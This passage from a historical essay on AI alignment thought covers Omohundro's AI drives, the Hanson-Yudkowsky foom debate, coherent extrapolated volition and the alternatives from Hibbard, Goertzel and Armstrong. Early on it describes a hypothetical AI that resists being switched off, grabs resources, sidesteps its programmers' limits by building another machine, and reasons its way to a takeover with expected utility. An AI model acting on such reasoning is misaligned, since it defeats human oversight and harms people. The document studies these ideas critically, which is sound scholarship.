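Steve Omohundro brought formal decision theory to this circle. At the Institute's 2007 Singularity Summit he presented *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, writing in the abstract that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design from John von Neumann's work in economics (Omohundro 2007). In a talk in Memphis the following March, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained why he expected machines to come closer to this design than people or companies do. He argued that competition and natural selection put pressure on people and companies to correct only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that examines its own design can look for every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix.

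He then asked what such an AI would do if its only goal were to play chess. It would improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. It would check each change carefully and write out its goals explicitly, because an edit that altered them could ruin its whole future by its present standards. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also gather space, energy and matter without caring whom it hurt. Programmers might try to give it a revulsion to changing its own code, but it could get around this by building another machine to do the forbidden computations. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in almost any sufficiently powerful system unless it was designed very carefully.

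He allowed exceptions. One, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that gives itself a desire for costly revenge and lets others know about it. The agent changes its goals this way to deter attacks, which makes its original goals safer.

*AI prediction case study 5*, which presents work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, separates Omohundro's claim that an AI could develop the drives he described from his claim that it very likely would. They found strong evidence for the first claim but thought the second needed further assumptions. An agent that isn't yet a utility maximizer may see becoming one as dangerous, because a maximizer sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and the agent may not understand its own values well enough to write them all down. It may also lose very little by staying as it is. People buy useless extended warranties, but they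 don't usually keep falling for the same trick until they are bankrupt. A group of agents might also agree to forgo strict rationality in order to get along. These are good reasons to doubt that the expected utility theorem, on which Omohundro relied, is enough to establish the second claim. The theorem shows only that an inconsistent agent can be exploited, and the agent's incentive to change depends on how often that happens.

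The drives Omohundro described gave the security argument a new premise, that a badly designed AI will try to take whatever it can. If so, it matters a great deal which AI first gets the chance. Omohundro didn't argue for a single AI, and his account of exploitation assumes there are other agents.

### Whether one project would pull far ahead

That chance exists only if one AI can outgrow everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one could, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

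Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps them secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

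Hanson also argued that a winner gets less far ahead when competitors copy each other, share technical standards and depend on each other for supplies. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, which he found encouraging.

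Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked the crucial ingredient, recursivity, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He distinguished three situations. In the first, progress is so smooth that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, one competitor will dominate unless they share what they know. In the third, even if the competitors have pooled everything they know up to a certain day, one of them makes the next discovery and can take over the world with it. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second and AI in the third.

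Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, which would be far faster growth than anything in the past. Yudkowsky answered in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, though he thought a slow foom was unlikely. A processor running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, so he thought a foom, if one happened at all, would probably seem fast to a human. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year foom, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping the AI secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

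Hanson agreed that if an AI could outgrow the world like this, and if nobody could prevent others from building one, the only reasonable strategy was to try to build a friendly one first. The two sides disagreed about the facts, and neither had direct evidence about self-improving AI.

Expected utility came into the debate as a way to predict what a hostile AI would do. Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead, which could share its technology and trade for a payoff of 10, or take over the universe for a payoff of 1,000. He called the choice "simple decision theory". With those numbers, and a payoff of zero for failure, the AI should attempt a takeover even if it had only a 2 percent chance of success, since 0.02 × 1,000 is 20, more than the 10 from trading. This is the clearest way claim 1 supported claim 3, and it requires no theorem about adding up people's utilities. If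 any AI that gets far enough ahead will maximize its own utility at everyone's expense, someone needs to make sure that the first one is friendly.

Yudkowsky also argued that a world with no singleton would be terrible even if no one AI could seize it. Beings able to attack each other would spend enormous resources on defense and race to grab whatever was left, and nobody could rescue the victims of a sadist in a remote star system. He asked for a singleton or, failing that, "certain stable global properties" that would prevent these outcomes. If AIs improved too slowly to take over, he would aim for a constitutional operating system controlled by a majority vote of uploaded people. That would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the voters would have final authority.

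Hanson granted that people might want a singleton if they could choose which kind, but he worried more about how they would get one. He wrote that announcing a plan to build an AI that will take over the world sounds like a declaration of total war, and could provoke serious conflict even if the AI had no hope of succeeding. Yudkowsky objected that his project had yet to hurt anyone, and that the programmers would not impose their own values because the AI would follow what humanity would want on reflection, as in CEV. Hanson replied that wanting the world to follow such a process is still a personal preference, and that many people would see the attempt to enforce it as an act of war. Yudkowsky thought this was like blaming someone who divides a pie fairly as if he had taken it all. The comparison leaves out Hanson's complaint that the others had not agreed to let him do the dividing.

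### One AI "for simplicity"

The Institute's writers spent less effort defending the single AI in later papers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a summary of the Institute's position, cites Omohundro for the claim that many AIs will converge toward maximizing some goal. It adds that most utility functions should be stable when an AI reflects on them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and an AI that prefers to be Friendly should likewise refuse to become anything else.

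They also thought that an intelligence explosion might be sudden, because by the time someone writes the right software there may be enough hardware to run many copies of it. The paper does not mention the Sysop, but recommends research on Friendly AI and international cooperation to avoid an arms race. It suggests programming an AI to follow the instructions that people would give if they had all of the AI's knowledge. The paper gives no procedure for cases where people would give different instructions.

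In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say in a footnote that they speak of one AI "for simplicity". They add that several AIs might improve themselves at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades, which could be even less predictable, but that they had no space to examine this scenario. In the next footnote they assume that the AI's goals take the form of a utility function over states of the world. They thus make Claims 1 and 3 as separate assumptions, without using either to support the other.

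They mainly argue that nobody knows what to put in the utility function. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe and forever, whatever moral theory people give it. If the theory is to maximize pleasure, the genie will fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel it. Telling the genie to satisfy people's desires isn't safe either. Individuals have inconsistent preferences, and different people's desires conflict, so the easiest solution may be to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

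Muehlhauser and Helm concentrate on the individual and do not use Harsanyi's theorem, though a reader might expect it here. They briefly mention the difficulty of comparing people's utilities, and they cite Harsanyi only for another theory, rule utilitarianism, in a list of moral theories they had no room to test. Brain studies suggest that people have one system that repeats whatever worked before and another that predicts the consequences of actions. If the second is more consistent than people's overall behavior, each person may have something like a "hidden" utility function that researchers could extract. Muehlhauser and Helm present this speculative proposal as an example of how research might proceed.

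They recommended building the machine's goals from an idealized version of people's values, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does. They hoped idealization would bring different people's values closer together, but they left open how close, and whose values the machine should start from.

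## Coherent extrapolated volition: one decision drawn from all of humanity

Yudkowsky had already proposed in May 2004 that an AI should start from the values of everyone alive, predict what they would want if they knew more and thought longer, and act where those wishes agree. He announced his essay on the proposal as "Collective Volition" in the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) and later renamed it *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV).

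### From a decision to a volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is A and his volition is B, because he would have asked for B if he had known.

Yudkowsky first described this difference in terms of expected utility, in *Constructing volition* (2003). He wrote that a person's decisions weight the utility of each outcome by the probability they give it, while their volition, to a first approximation, uses the true probability. Suppose Fred is 80 percent sure that the diamond is in box A, but it isn't. If the diamond has a utility of 1, choosing box A has an expected utility of 0.8 according to his beliefs and 0 according to the facts.

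Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, objected that many different pairs of utilities and beliefs lead to the same choices. If so, nobody can tell from Fred's choices alone which utilities to keep when correcting his beliefs. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with two spinning wheels, one of them one-tenth red and the other nine-tenths red. Suppose someone would rather get a chocolate cone if the first wheel lands on red than a vanilla cone if the second does. If her beliefs about the wheels are accurate, she must like chocolate more than nine times as much as vanilla, compared with getting no cone. But she might instead prefer vanilla and have strange beliefs about the wheels. Yudkowsky replied that an AI need not rely on choices alone, because it could look inside people's heads for the parts that hold likings and the parts that hold beliefs. He expected these parts to overlap,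 and he admitted that people are too inconsistent to have a utility function in the strict sense.

The 2004 version does much more than correct people's beliefs. The AI also predicts what they would want if they thought faster. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler plan after another week's thought. The AI also considers what kind of person each of us wishes to be. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and without it he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, the AI models people growing up together and changing each other's minds, since nobody's views develop in isolation.

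He named three ways in which such a prediction can be a poor guide to action:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know today.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred may reject a banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he agrees as soon as he hears the explanation. At a medium distance he needs a long education first, and at a long distance he finds the volition incomprehensible.

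Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

### Agreement as the condition for acting

The "coherent" in CEV refers to agreement between people. In the 2004 rules, coherence rises as more people want the same thing and want it more strongly. It falls as more people oppose it, although muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky later restated CEV in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, by which time he thought it too difficult for a first attempt. The article gives an example in which nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

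In coherent extrapolated volition, "coherent" refers to agreement among people, whereas the coherence arguments about taxi rides and money pumps use the word for the consistency of one agent's choices. A thousand people could each have consistent preferences and still agree on nothing. If they all had the taxi passenger's circular preferences, they would agree completely, but a driver could exploit each of them.

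CEV's closest concept to inconsistent choice is muddle, which doesn't disqualify anyone. Arbital describes a person choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could help her by offering all three at once, by working out which she would enjoy most, or by letting her choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to her because her circular preferences leave her with no utility function to put into the sum.

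Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to increase agreement, since some disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians want opposite things for each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. This was a guess about psychology, and he planned for the possibility that it was wrong. The programmers could try extrapolating somewhat further, or in a different order, but the AI must never manufacture agreement. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might still not agree enough to form a single volition.

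### How far it resembles a weighted sum

Strength of preference counts in CEV, as it does in a sum of utilities. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. Adding utilities with equal weights can give the same result. If 60 people would each gain 1 from a proposal and 10 people would each lose 7, the total is 60 − 70 = −10, so the proposal loses despite its majority.

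Yudkowsky's next rule, that blocking something should take less agreement than starting it, doesn't fit a fixed weighted sum. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI makes a change only if the gains are at least twice the losses. Moving from A to B would bring some people gains of 60 and others losses of 50, so the AI stays at A. If the world had started at B, moving to A would bring gains of 50 and losses of 60, so the AI would stay at B. A fixed weighted sum is 10 higher for B than for A wherever the world starts. It could match the rule only if people objected to the change itself and their utilities already included that objection.

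Yudkowsky applied the same caution to uncertain predictions. If there were an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify filling everyone's life with them today. An expected-utility calculation doesn't make that distinction. If the cheesecakes would be worth 100 units of utility and making them would use up 10, the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so an AI that maximized expected utility would start making them now.

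A weighted sum also ranks every pair of options, while CEV was supposed to leave options open where people's wishes conflict. If the extrapolation showed too much spread and muddle, an early AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky rejected a fixed utility function for the AI. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, he described a naive plan in which people and the AI both maximize expected utility, and the programmers copy people's utility functions into the AI. He thought even this plan was better than telling the AI to satisfy people's utility functions, because an AI with that goal might alter people to make them easy to satisfy. But people do not maximize expected utility, so he wanted the AI to ask what extrapolated humanity would decide, which he considered a more general question than what it would want. For instance,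 humanity might have to decide whether to look for the best possible outcome or settle for a good enough one. He also pointed out that the original theorems start with decisions and derive utilities from them.

Expected utility theory also influenced CEV by serving as a warning. Yudkowsky recalled that one of his first worries about Friendly AI was that a self-modifying maximizer with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function, so any mistake the programmers made in it would be permanent. He therefore looked for a goal that people could correct after the AI was running, rather than writing down one utility function for all of humanity.

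### The rules after two days

The rules about agreement and influence lasted two days before Yudkowsky decided that he had confused two projects. One was the "initial dynamic", the first process the AI runs, which is meant to find out what code humanity would want it to run next. The other was a "Nice Place to Live", his picture of life under CEV, in which the AI would set a few background rules that people could learn, without managing the details of their lives. He moved the rules about agreement to the second project.

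He reasoned that a process that requires compromise on everything also requires compromise on how to end compromise. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely. He left the old rules in the essay to show that he was still working on it, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. He had demoted only the rules and kept the plan to start from everyone's extrapolated wishes, although an old LessWrong wiki entry says he considered CEV obsolete almost at once.

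The change makes CEV harder to compare with a weighted sum. The first step no longer includes the veto, which a sum cannot reproduce, and Yudkowsky never gave an exact formula to replace it. In the rest of the essay he often writes as if extrapolated people would simply vote. The vote could produce a new superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution, so the first AI might not govern for long, though a single AI would still run the process that chose its successor.

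### Why the process had to be collective

An AI could instead fulfill each person's extrapolated wish separately. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad first one. He argued that a collective process could later hand choices to individuals, but separate individual processes could not redesign the rules for how they interact, or even the definition of an individual. The programmers would therefore have to get these right forever on the first try, a situation he called a one-way hatch.

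Yudkowsky used infants to illustrate the problem with extrapolating each person's wishes separately. An AI that followed only the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old might turn it into a strange super-infant, because it is the parents who think babies should become adults. Most people would object, but an individual process would ignore them. Christian Rovner, a libertarian reader, was uncomfortable that CEV could coerce people who disagreed. Yudkowsky answered that making everyone live under libertarian rules is also a choice on humanity's behalf. He wrote that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a process that allowed coercion, but he wasn't sure, so he chose the option that he thought people could reverse.

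However, this way out is available only if the majority chooses it. A majority that liked controlling everyone could use its first decision to make that control permanent. Yudkowsky guessed that the first decision might include a bill of rights that would bind all later systems, even if people changed their minds.

Yudkowsky also argued that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. If al-Qaeda programmers were skilled enough to build a working AI and afraid of making a mistake, he would advise them to look beyond their present opinions and include the whole world. They would give him the same advice, since they could hardly persuade him to include only Muslims. If every careful project followed this advice, there would be less reason to fight over who built the AI, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two such projects would have nothing left to fight over.

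Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program an answer into an AI, but both could accept an AI that follows the evidence. A commenter on that entry doubted that equal votes would prevent conflict, because they would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project needs. A rich person might prefer weights based on current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Sections added in response defend "people who are still alive" as a simple group that includes everyone now in a position to object. That explains why the rule is easy to agree on, but someone who expects to lose power under it still has a reason to fight.

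None of this requires that there be only one AI. Yudkowsky's argument for a single AI still relied on the danger of someone else building one first. He expected careless programmers to eventually build a self-improving AI that would kill everyone, so he thought a careful project had to finish before they did.

### The Last Judge and the cruel majority

Because the process could run exactly as designed and still produce something terrible, Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Under his proposal, the programmers could stop the AI but could not adjust the result to suit themselves.

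He was uneasy about letting people today veto the future. An American abolitionist in 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been so disgusted by interracial marriage that he wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. Any good future will contain something that horrifies us, so a judge might reject it for the wrong reason. He left the question of whether the AI needed a judge at all for later theoretical work.

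The harder case was a cruel majority. If only 20 percent of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation, the other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Among the voters, this rule would harm only the kind minority, who would be distressed by it. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had hoped a Sysop would prevent such a "hell polis", but now the AI itself might permit it. A weighted sum wouldn't protect the victims either, because they don't exist yet and have no utilities to add.

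Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but would not build in a ban. He expected that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong, and choosing the result in advance would take the decision away from humanity. If the judge rejected the result, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an idealized human with a push toward altruism. He allowed them about three attempts, because with sixteen they would be searching for an answer they liked.

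Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT* (2011), the opening of a planned book on ethics and superintelligence, set off an argument about safeguards for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). One commenter suggested a panel of judges or a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's donors. Others replied that any design could use the same safeguards, so they were no reason to prefer CEV. A defender answered that the safeguards at least made CEV better than building no AI. A critic agreed, but nobody had suggested that alternative.

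Arbital's account includes a version of the donor veto. The AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result for everyone. If the result was rejected, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the second result was also rejected, the AI would shut down. The contributors couldn't edit the outcome, but they would have a veto that the 2004 essay had reserved for the programmers or a judge appointed by the programmers.

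Arbital also mentions Bostrom's parliamentary model, a method for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for the rival theories each have limited influence, and can use much of it on the decision that concerns them most. If the method were applied to people's wishes, a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them from an indifferent majority. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in the original version, where a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim, while any other dictator would create a heaven worth 1 to each person. If the bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. An outcome worth 0 would be better for her, so the 1 percent could demand the entire future in exchange for not hurting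 anyone. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023. A fixed weighted sum doesn't give the 1 percent this bargaining power, although it could still favor them if their utilities were on a large enough scale.

### How CEV became a utility function

Later writers usually described CEV as a way to set the goals of a single AI. By March 2010, Roko Mijic had listed CEV as one example of a wider class of plans, and one of his criteria for the class was a single superintelligence that takes control of the entire reachable future "with whatever goal function is decided upon". Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented it as a system for discovering what goals we would want on reflection. In 2011, the outline in Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT* called it perhaps the most developed plan for "the singleton's goal system". In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that the AI would have a utility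 function and recommended idealized preferences as a source for it.

Mennen took the last step in January 2013, when he used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum. The old LessWrong wiki entry, which cites work from September 2011 and so can't be older than that, says that the initial dynamic "would be used to generate the AI's utility function". LessWrong's current entry on CEV still contained that sentence after an edit in April 2026.

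Extrapolated humanity could decide to build an AI that maximizes a utility function, so the new description is compatible with the old one. But the new description makes this one possible decision the purpose of the extrapolation, and it omits the legislature, the constitution and the orderly shutdown. The texts don't show that Harsanyi's theorem caused the change, since Mijic and Muehlhauser were writing about a single goal system before Mennen's post.

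Yudkowsky later took a position somewhere in between. In a March 2013 comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, he asked what was supposed to go wrong if people had utility functions and the AI just added them. He knew of theorems by Stuart Armstrong suggesting that, without adding utilities in some sense, it is very hard to avoid missing chances to make everyone better off. But he wasn't sure he accepted them morally. He imagined a trade with a paperclip maximizer in which he gets one small happy being for every star it gets to turn into paperclips. He would refuse this split of the gains even though it left him better off. He suggested scaling the utilities so that each side affected an equal amount of matter. Mennen replied that a sum could handle the case by giving the paperclip maximizer a tiny weight or none. That is true, but Yudkowsky's objection was about which weights are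 fair, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

### Hibbard's and Goertzel's alternatives

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that Yudkowsky had ignored politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that the Singularity Institute was unlikely to build a true AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense, and that even if it did, the government would take over the project. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicized the work. Hibbard also pointed out that if CEV failed to find agreement and shut itself down, nothing would stop someone else from building a different AI.

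Hibbard doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge, and he objected to computing a "final" will of humanity when history has never had a final state. The 2004 essay partly answers both points. Yudkowsky expected some questions to remain open, and he called CEV an initial process, perhaps only a "breathing space" for humanity to grow up in. He said much less about politics. He dismissed the question of terrorists building an AI as a distraction from the well-meaning researchers who would probably build one first. Hibbard, however, was worried about governments, and a safe shutdown does little good if a rival project continues.

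Hibbard proposed that the AI learn to recognize human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's happiness with a formula, give heavy weight to the future, and keep interacting with people as it learned. This is closer to a weighted sum than CEV is. Unhappiness would count for more than happiness, and Hibbard saw something similar in CEV, but the two rules differ. If unhappiness counts double, the AI rejects a change that makes one person 3 units happier and another 2 units unhappier, because the change scores 3 − 4 = −1. Yudkowsky's rule protected the status quo from a change with too little support, whether or not the change made anyone unhappy.

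Yudkowsky's main reply was that an AI trained to produce smiles might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that this assumes a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling people from drawings. His answer shows that a capable AI could tell a face from a drawing, but not that it would have a reason to care about the difference. The two argued about it again in June 2006. In an email of 6 June, Yudkowsky explained that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published the idea, and maintained that the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused him of confusing a general framework for motivating an AI with one primitive type of neural network.

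In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) objected to extrapolation itself. He rewrote the story of Fred and Steve to be about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because she is clever and attractive, but the AI finds that she reminds him of his mother and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted, so it concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought that most people would be very wary of an AI that told them this and acted on it, and that part of being Fred is finding out such things for himself. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would leave the details of individual lives alone, which would give Fred some protection, but this was one of the features he had moved out of the initial dynamic.

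In Goertzel's alternative, the AI looks for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets people hold now. He thought programmers could already test a simple version on small artificial agents. He warned against repairing an inconsistent set one belief at a time, because in his experiments with a reasoning program this sometimes ended very far from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to it. He suspected CEV could end up far from people's current goals and beliefs in the same way.

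The result also depends on choices the method leaves open, such as which kind of average to use. Suppose one candidate set is at distances of 0, 0 and 5 from three people's views, and another is at a distance of 2 from each. The first has the smaller average distance, 1.67 against 2. But if the AI averages the squares of the distances, the second has the smaller average, 4 against 8.33. Goertzel considered this freedom an advantage and suspected that CEV would leave just as much open if anyone spelled it out. A commenter, Ed Porter, asked about the strength of people's desires, since something very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a milder wish of the majority. Goertzel agreed that a fuller version would have to address such details. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he renamed the idea in 2012 because readers had confused aggregating people's values with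 averaging them. He now wanted a creative blend of different views.

Goertzel did not think anyone yet knew whether a single superintelligence was best, and he saw no need to decide. Coherent Aggregated Volition could supply the goals for an AI that ruled alone or for one among others of roughly equal power. Programmers could also vary its settings to produce a group of AIs with different goals, all derived from the same population.

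## Armstrong's plan to build one person's utility function

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a utility function for each person, and real people don't have one. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that brain research might uncover something close to it. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published his Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for an AI to build a utility function from the conflicting things one person wants at roughly one moment. He gave the plan a little over a 10 percent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

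### Why behavior is not enough

Armstrong had co-written a paper proving that the obvious way to learn what someone wants, watching what she does, can't work on its own. As he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an observer can't infer a person's preferences without assuming something about how rational she is, or vice versa.

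Suppose a woman eats cake every evening. She may want cake and be good at getting what she wants, want to avoid cake and be perfectly bad at it, or want nothing in particular and eat from habit. All three explanations fit every evening so far, and watching her for another year won't show which is right. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because reversing both her goal and her competence makes the explanation barely longer.

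Wei Dai raised a similar problem about beliefs and utilities in 2003, and Yudkowsky answered that an AI could look inside people's heads. Armstrong's agenda is largely an attempt to say what the AI should look for there.

### Partial preferences

Armstrong's plan uses what he called partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a person's mental model of some small part of the world. For example, someone thinking about going to a film would rather go with a friend than alone. Her mental model contains only the film, herself and the friend, so the comparison doesn't depend on the rest of the universe. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels it.

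Armstrong acknowledged that treating these judgments as a person's preferences is an assumption. He defended the assumption by pointing out that when people knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from what they are modeling internally.

The AI would also have to work out what a pattern of brain activity refers to. Armstrong thought it could do this by checking what behavior the pattern predicts. A pattern labeled as hunger should predict that the person will eat, so the label is wrong if the pattern instead predicts that she will have sex.

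At any moment a person has only a few partial preferences in mind, so the AI has to find out what she would think if someone asked. But a question can create a new preference, and a long series of questions can lead her to almost any preference. Armstrong therefore allowed only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that don't take her far from her ordinary state of mind.

Armstrong thought the hardest problem was that human values are underdefined. He imagined someone breeding a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Our objections to slavery assume coercion, and we are used to people enjoying roughly what they want, so our intuitions about this case conflict. He proposed giving less weight to people's answers about such extreme cases. He also wanted the AI to be wary of futures in which our moral categories break down. A future like *Star Trek*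 would be fine, because its characters face choices we already understand.

### A weighted sum inside one person

Once it has the partial preferences, the AI groups similar ones and extends each group to cover every possible situation. It then puts them on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. In 2019 Armstrong was using a scale that sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. He told the Future of Life Institute that he hadn't found a scale with all the formal properties one would want. The same problem arises when comparing different people's utilities.

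Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A woman has a craving for cake with weight 3 and a wish for health with weight 2. If each option gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies each wish, her utility function is

U = 3 × craving + 2 × health.

Eating the cake satisfies only her craving and scores 3. Skipping it satisfies only her wish for health and scores 2, so eating it ranks higher. But she also has a preference about her preferences, which Armstrong called a meta-preference: she wants cravings to count half as much. This reduces the craving's weight from 3 to 1.5, so skipping the cake now ranks higher.

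The formula has the same form as Harsanyi's, with one woman's wishes in place of a population, but Armstrong didn't derive the addition from a unanimity condition. He added the wishes together because he thought a person's wishes are rarely exact opposites, so maximizing the sum will usually produce a compromise. Under the original weights, a fruit dessert that satisfies the craving at 0.7 and health at 0.8 would score 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.7, beating both other options. This works only when a good compromise exists. A dessert that satisfied each wish at 0.3 would score 1.5 and lose.

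Armstrong also didn't add all the preferences together. Some concern the kind of person one is, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself rather than wanting somebody to understand them. He thought these were more fragile, and suggested using a smoothed version of the minimum to combine them. This protects the least satisfied preference, much as an AI that favors the worse-off protects the worst-off person.

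Armstrong tested the procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, and its preferences are as messy as a person's. In this model, a meta-preference subtracts a fixed amount from a weight instead of multiplying it. For the woman with the craving, subtracting 1.5 gives the same result as halving. But if her craving had weight 5 and her wish for health weight 3, halving would reduce the craving to 2.5, and health would outweigh it, while subtracting 1.5 would reduce it only to 3.5, and it would still outweigh health. Someone who wishes her cravings counted for less could mean either operation.

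The robot example also showed how a default rule can create a preference. The robot dislikes seeing objects move along a conveyor belt, but its preferences don't cover whether a blue egg is better on the belt or off it. The procedure gives both categories the same average value, which makes some places on the belt better than the floor. Armstrong called the resulting values very odd. The robot avoids them because it has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, but a person without such a meta-preference would keep them.

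Armstrong wanted the function to stay close to the person's present values, which is the main way his plan differs from coherent extrapolated volition. He imagined a version of himself, Mahatma Armstrong, who keeps remaking himself to be more compassionate. The Mahatma comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks just as much, and finally gets rid of people because they damage mountains. To avoid this, Armstrong was willing to accept a messy function that the person would recognize as her own. The drawback is that a cruel person would get a cruel function, because the AI would correct her factual mistakes but not her cruelty.

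### Why he wanted a utility function

Armstrong knew that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He still wanted to build one in his agenda, mainly because utility functions seem to be more stable when an agent can modify itself. He expected people's preferences to settle before long, and he preferred to choose a sensible result rather than let them drift to one. He added that a utility function is easier to transfer from one agent to another.

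Armstrong used the coherence argument to explain why values wander. He told the Future of Life Institute that without a utility function "you just lose value", and gave an example about desserts. Someone trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and then cherry pie for maple pie. If she is next offered the mousse, she may complete the cycle once before she sees that it is ridiculous and stops, having lost very little. But the dessert she ends up with depends on the order of the offers, and Armstrong didn't want humanity's values to depend on such accidents.

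This use of the money pump is milder than Omohundro's, because nobody has to exploit the person, but it also proves less. In the same interview, Armstrong said that a utility function can represent nearly any preferences, including ones that depend on the order in which a person meets her options. If so, having a utility function doesn't protect her from the order of the offers. Her protection comes mostly from choosing one function and keeping it.

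### From one person to many

Armstrong left out of the agenda how to combine different people's utilities, because he thought it would distract from the harder work on individuals. He mentioned that one could put the utilities on some semi-plausible scale and add them.

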